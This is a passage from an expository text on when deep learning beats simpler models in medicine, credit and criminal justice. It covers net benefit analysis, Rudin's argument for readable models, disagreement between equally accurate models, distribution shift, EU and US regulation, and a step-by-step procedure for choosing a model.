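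The trial did not include a shallow method, so it measures what deep learning added to clinical practice, not the performance gap between deep and shallow methods. The closest shallow equivalent is the older detection software used in American clinics, which relied largely on hand-designed features. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms read with and without such software for about 324,000 women and found that it did not improve radiologists' accuracy. The two results come from different countries and periods, but the contrast fits the evidence from ImageNet.

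### Life outcomes that hardly any method predicts

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether a very detailed table would be enough to predict the course of a child's life. Its organisers gave researchers data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The 160 teams used methods ranging from linear regression to neural networks, and the organisers scored their predictions on held-back data.

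The results, published in 2020, were poor for every team. The best R squared was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression on four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the prediction method. Methods are expected to perform similarly when the irreducible error is high, but the sample was also small. Only half of the families were in the training set, with about six variables for each training family, so the methods could have missed a subtle pattern.

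Later work on life events used far more data. In 2023, researchers in Denmark and the United States introduced life2vec, a transformer trained on national registers covering about six million people in Denmark. It represents each life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change in income. Its predictions of which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years scored about 11% higher than those of the best alternative on a measure of correlation. This shows that a sequence model can find additional signal in life histories when trained on millions of them. It does not overturn the Fragile Families result, because early death is a different outcome and often follows a recorded illness.

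### Does the gap follow the complexity of the input?

The gap broadly increases from short tables to records to images, but input size predicts it poorly. The Fragile Families data had hundreds of times as many columns as a typical credit table, but sophisticated methods gained almost nothing. A mammogram has millions of pixels, but it also has local shapes that combine into larger ones, and large collections of labelled examples exist. The theory of layered features predicts a gap for mammograms and no gap for a wide table of survey answers.

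Input complexity can't fully explain the accuracy gap, even for records. On EHRSHOT, with the same patients and codes, the pretrained network led by 5 points on hospital outcomes but trailed by 4 on new diagnoses. The gap therefore depends on how the outcome relates to the record. In the delirium study, the gap on the same task grew from under 1 point to 5 when the model moved to other hospitals.

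The ranking by input type also reflects other differences between the models. The deep models for records and text were usually pretrained on extra data, and sometimes had inputs that the shallow models never received. A cleaner test would give boosted trees and a deep network the same full record, and would train the network both with and without pretraining. The trees' version of the record would include counts and trends for several periods. This test is most needed in credit, where nearly all comparisons use application forms and summary columns, although lenders also hold long transaction histories that are much more like medical records.

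## Choosing a model when errors are costly

Whether a small lead in test scores justifies a deep network depends on how serious the errors are, which accuracy and AUC do not measure. For example, missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, measures both kinds of error on one scale.

### From test scores to net benefit

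Suppose that treating a patient who has a disease brings a benefit $B$, and treating one who doesn't have it causes a harm $H$. If the patient's risk is $p$, treatment is worthwhile when $pB > (1-p)H$. As *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains, the risk $t$ at which the two sides are equal satisfies

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{H}{B}$$

At a threshold of 10%, this ratio is 1/9. A doctor who orders a biopsy at any risk above 10% therefore considers one detected cancer worth nine unnecessary biopsies. Net benefit uses the same exchange rate. For $n$ people,

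$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 invented patients, of whom 100 have the disease, with $t$ at 10%.

| | Treat nobody | Treat everyone | Simple model | Deep model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 0 | 100 | 80 | 84 |
| False alarms | 0 | 900 | 180 | 171 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 10% | 80% | 81.3% |
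| Net benefit per 1,000 people | 0 | 0 | 60 | 65 |

Per 1,000 people, the deep model finds four more cases than the simple model. It also raises nine fewer false alarms, which is worth one more case, so the net gain is five cases. Accuracy would rank treating nobody above both models. A model that finds more cases can still be worse if it raises too many false alarms. If the deep model found 84 cases with 225 false alarms, its net benefit would be 59, slightly below that of the simple model.

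Researchers should choose the threshold based on the consequences of treatment, before anyone looks at the scores. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* (2026) used thresholds of 5% to 20%, which are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% but below the risk at which, according to the paper, it would be unreasonable not to act. *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening* notes that some doctors might act on a 10% risk of a blinding disease and others only at 20%. Researchers therefore plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds.

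A higher AUC doesn't guarantee a higher net benefit, because the predicted risks also have to be accurate. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, describe two models of prostate cancer risk with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUC was somewhat miscalibrated. Neither model had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man with a raised blood marker, unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%, and few men would accept a cancer risk that high before having one.

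### What the gain has to pay for

Some of a deep model's extra requirements apply to every patient. Suppose it needs an additional blood test, and a doctor would order at most 200 such tests to find one case. Testing 1,000 people then offsets the benefit of finding 5 cases, which cancels the whole gain.

Other costs are roughly fixed. Someone has to check the model for faults, explain its predictions and retrain it when conditions change. If this work costs 200,000 euros a year more than for the simple model, and finding a case is worth 5,000 euros, the extra cost equals the value of 40 cases. A programme that screens 20,000 people a year finds 100 more cases, for a net gain of 60. A hospital that screens 2,000 finds 10 more, for a net loss of 30. The break-even point is 8,000 people a year.

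These costs depend partly on the law. American lenders have to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which is easier with a scoring sheet than with a neural network. In medicine, updating a model can require another submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changes to a device with premarket approval generally need a supplement, unless they follow a change plan agreed in advance and the device remains safe and effective. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its final guidance on such plans for AI.

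### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that many of the problems with black box models are avoidable. These models are either secret or too complicated for a person to understand. A common remedy is to fit a second model that approximates the first and use it to explain the first. Rudin instead recommends using a model that people can read, because it is usually about as accurate on tables with meaningful columns.

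Interpreting a model can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In the end, the most accurate models used only a few meaningful columns.

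Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant in Broward County will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, the commercial program discussed earlier. This is good evidence against buying COMPAS but weak evidence against deep networks, because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it.

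Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes are unreliable. An explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary, and one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Even an explanation that closely matches the black box's predictions can use different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin objects that the scores may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. For images, explanations often highlight the pixels that influenced a network. Rudin shows a picture for which the highlighted areas are nearly the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

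Complicated models also make practical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information. If clerks enter 1% of items wrongly and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three items. A judge who can't see COMPAS's formula may also not realise that it leaves out something the judge knows, such as how serious the current crime is.

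Rudin concedes that good readable models take more effort to build. The algorithm behind the three rules searches a family of models $F$ for the one that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the search adds a rule only if the rule lowers the training error by at least 1 percentage point. Such searches can take impractically long in the worst case, but this one took less than a minute on the Broward County data. Many organisations also lack analysts with the right training, and a company can charge more for a secret model than for three rules that anyone can copy.

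Rudin suggested two laws. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The other, weaker law would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

### Replies to Rudin

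The argument applies best to short tables. For raw images and text, no one can write a short rule over pixels or letters that competes with a deep network. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, but argues that networks can be made partly readable without losing accuracy. For example, some networks output a label along with the similar patches from training images that it was based on. A person can see which patches the network matched, but a deep network still calculates the similarity, and its measure of similarity may differ from a person's.

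A second objection is that giving up accuracy also harms people. If the two models in the worked example screened a million people, choosing the simple one would lose the equivalent of 5,000 detected cases. The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument in 2019 that careful tests of accuracy and reliability often matter more than an explanation, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. This objection counts against rejecting black boxes in general, and against assuming that an equally accurate readable model exists before anyone has found one. It doesn't refute Rudin's proposed ban, which applies only when there is such a model.

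It is also doubtful that readable models help people make better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow them more closely. Those who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

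These participants were not experts, and they were using a finished model. An analyst who spends weeks looking for faults in a model before it goes into use may benefit much more from being able to read it. The experiment weakens the claim that readability helps the judge or doctor who receives a prediction, but not the claim that it helps the people who build and check the model.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

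In the worked example, the simple model makes 200 errors and the deep one 187, but these totals don't determine how many of the 1,000 patients the models disagree about. It could be as few as 13, if the simple model makes every mistake the deep one does, or as many as 387, if they have no mistakes in common.

Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured such conflicts in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). On the Broward County data, they found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of defendants. The prediction for 44% of defendants depended on which of the linear models within that margin was used. Readable models have this problem too. A defendant can read all three of Rudin's rules and still object that another equally accurate list would have predicted no arrest.

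Simply retraining a deep network can change its predictions. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google (2020) trained networks to detect eye disease, starting each from different random weights. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

Counting the people whose predictions differ between good models shows how many people the choice of model affects. If there are many, an organisation could average several models or send the disputed cases to a person, because a prediction that changes with the random starting weights is a poor reason for a decision such as denying someone bail.

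### Shortcuts and changed conditions

A model can score well by using a pattern that holds only in the data it was given. Rudin cites a chest X-ray network, studied by John Zech and colleagues, that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images. The word describes the X-ray machine, but hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. The researchers measured an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the hospital systems that supplied the training data, and 0.82 on images from another system.

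Readable models can learn shortcuts too, but people are more likely to notice them. In the 1990s, researchers compared models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. A rule-based model trained on the same data revealed that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so treating them as low-risk could have endangered them. The researchers feared that the network had learned this pattern and others they hadn't discovered, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues showed that an additive model could match the accuracy of random forests on pneumonia data while making the asthma effect visible, so doctors could remove it.

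Conditions can also change after a model goes into use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone, controlled by a deep network, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat it easily. This example doesn't show that a shallow method would have performed better, and comparisons of deep and shallow methods have given mixed results.

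| Task | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delirium in intensive care | different hospitals | the language model lost 2.3 points of AUC and boosted trees 6.9 |
| 142 tables in *Beyond IID* | in some tables, test rows from new groups | pretrained networks did relatively worse on these tables |
| Tables tested by Jeffares and colleagues | more unusual rows | the network's error grew faster than the trees' |

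In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), Josh Gardner, Zoran Popović and Ludwig Schmidt compared many methods on 15 tasks. Models that were more accurate under the original conditions also tended to be more accurate under new conditions. Training methods designed for robustness could reduce the drop in accuracy, but doing so lowered accuracy under the original conditions. Neither deep nor shallow models were consistently more robust.

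Shallow models can also fail badly, so even a simple one needs testing at the hospital that will use it. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a sepsis alarm based on logistic regression and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In a 2021 study at the University of Michigan's hospital, Andrew Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63. The alarm missed two thirds of sepsis cases, even though it issued alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

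### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act regulates models mainly by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring, recruitment and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. The technology codes in a 2026 amendment include systems that process structured data as well as generative AI, so the rules can also cover boosted trees.

The transparency rule, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires that organisations using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must provide instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any foreseeable conditions that could affect that accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The accuracy rule, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent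 performance throughout the system's life. Neither rule bans black boxes, sets a minimum accuracy or requires, as Rudin does, that a black box be compared with a readable model.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the following dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices
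- 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities

Other high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore introduce a credit model in early 2027 and avoid these duties by leaving its design unchanged, even if a newer model would be better. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

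American banking regulators have taken a lighter approach. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, it covers AI models except generative and agentic ones, so it applies to an ordinary neural network that predicts loan defaults but not to a chatbot.

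The guidance took effect immediately but is not binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The consultancy KPMG adds that supervisors can still criticise poor risk management if it is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. Both legal systems leave the choice between a deep and a shallow model largely to the organisation using the model.

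### A step-by-step procedure

The procedure below starts with the cheapest model and moves to a more complicated one only if the likely gain exceeds the extra cost. The user first chooses the threshold $t$, estimates the extra cost of a complicated model and sets aside the most recent data. For the programme that screens 20,000 people a year, the 200,000 euros are equivalent to 2 cases per 1,000 people.

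1. Fit a simple baseline, such as logistic regression or a short scoring sheet, and compare its net benefit with treating everyone and treating nobody. In the worked example, a perfect model would reach 100 per 1,000, so the baseline's 60 leaves room for a gain of at most 40. Go on if a realistic share of that room is larger than the extra cost. If only one person in 1,000 had the disease, finding every case could not repay a cost of 2, and the search could stop here.

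2. Tune boosted trees on the same data. If they beat the baseline by more than their own extra cost, they become the model to beat. If they only tie with it on many thousands of rows and a few dozen columns, keep the baseline. Go on if the trees win, if the sample is small, or if the full records contain images, text or long histories that the columns summarise poorly.

3. Try a pretrained network, which for a table means a tabular foundation model. As far as possible, give the shallow models the same information, for instance by adding trends to a table of averages. Go on if the network's lead is larger than its extra cost, as it is in the example, where the gain is 5 and the cost is 2.

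4. Calculate a confidence interval for the gap on test cases that played no part in tuning, comparing both models on the same people. Suppose the deep model finds 10 cases that the simple one misses and misses 6 that the simple one finds. It also avoids 50 of the simple model's false alarms and raises 41 new ones. With 1,000 test patients, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −3 to 13 cases per 1,000. With 10,000 patients and the same proportions, it runs from 2.4 to 7.6, entirely above the cost of 2. Go on if the interval is above the cost. If it also includes a substantial loss, collect more data before making a large investment.

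Vickers and colleagues warn against requiring statistical significance when a decision cannot wait. A doctor has to decide what to do for today's patient, and the option with the highest estimated net benefit is the best choice even if the estimate is uncertain. In their hypothetical biopsy study, a model looked clearly useful with 600 patients, but showing a significant advantage at a threshold of 7.5% would have taken about 12,000. Buying a new system can usually wait, so uncertainty is a better reason to delay a purchase.

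5. Search for a simple model that does equally well. Try several kinds, such as a short tree, a scoring sheet and an additive model, because Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among readable classifiers. The deep model is useful here even if nobody deploys it, since its score shows how much accuracy is available. Check the best candidate on fresh cases, because the winner of a search tends to look better than it is. If it trails the deep model by less than 2 cases per 1,000, use the simple one. Go on with the deep model only if the difference is larger.

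6. Test both models on the later data and, if possible, at another site. Check whether the predicted risks still match the outcomes, whether any group does much worse, and how many people get different predictions from the two models. Deploy the deep model only if its lead still exceeds its extra cost and these checks reveal no serious fault. Keep the simple model running alongside it, and repeat the comparison whenever enough new outcomes are available.
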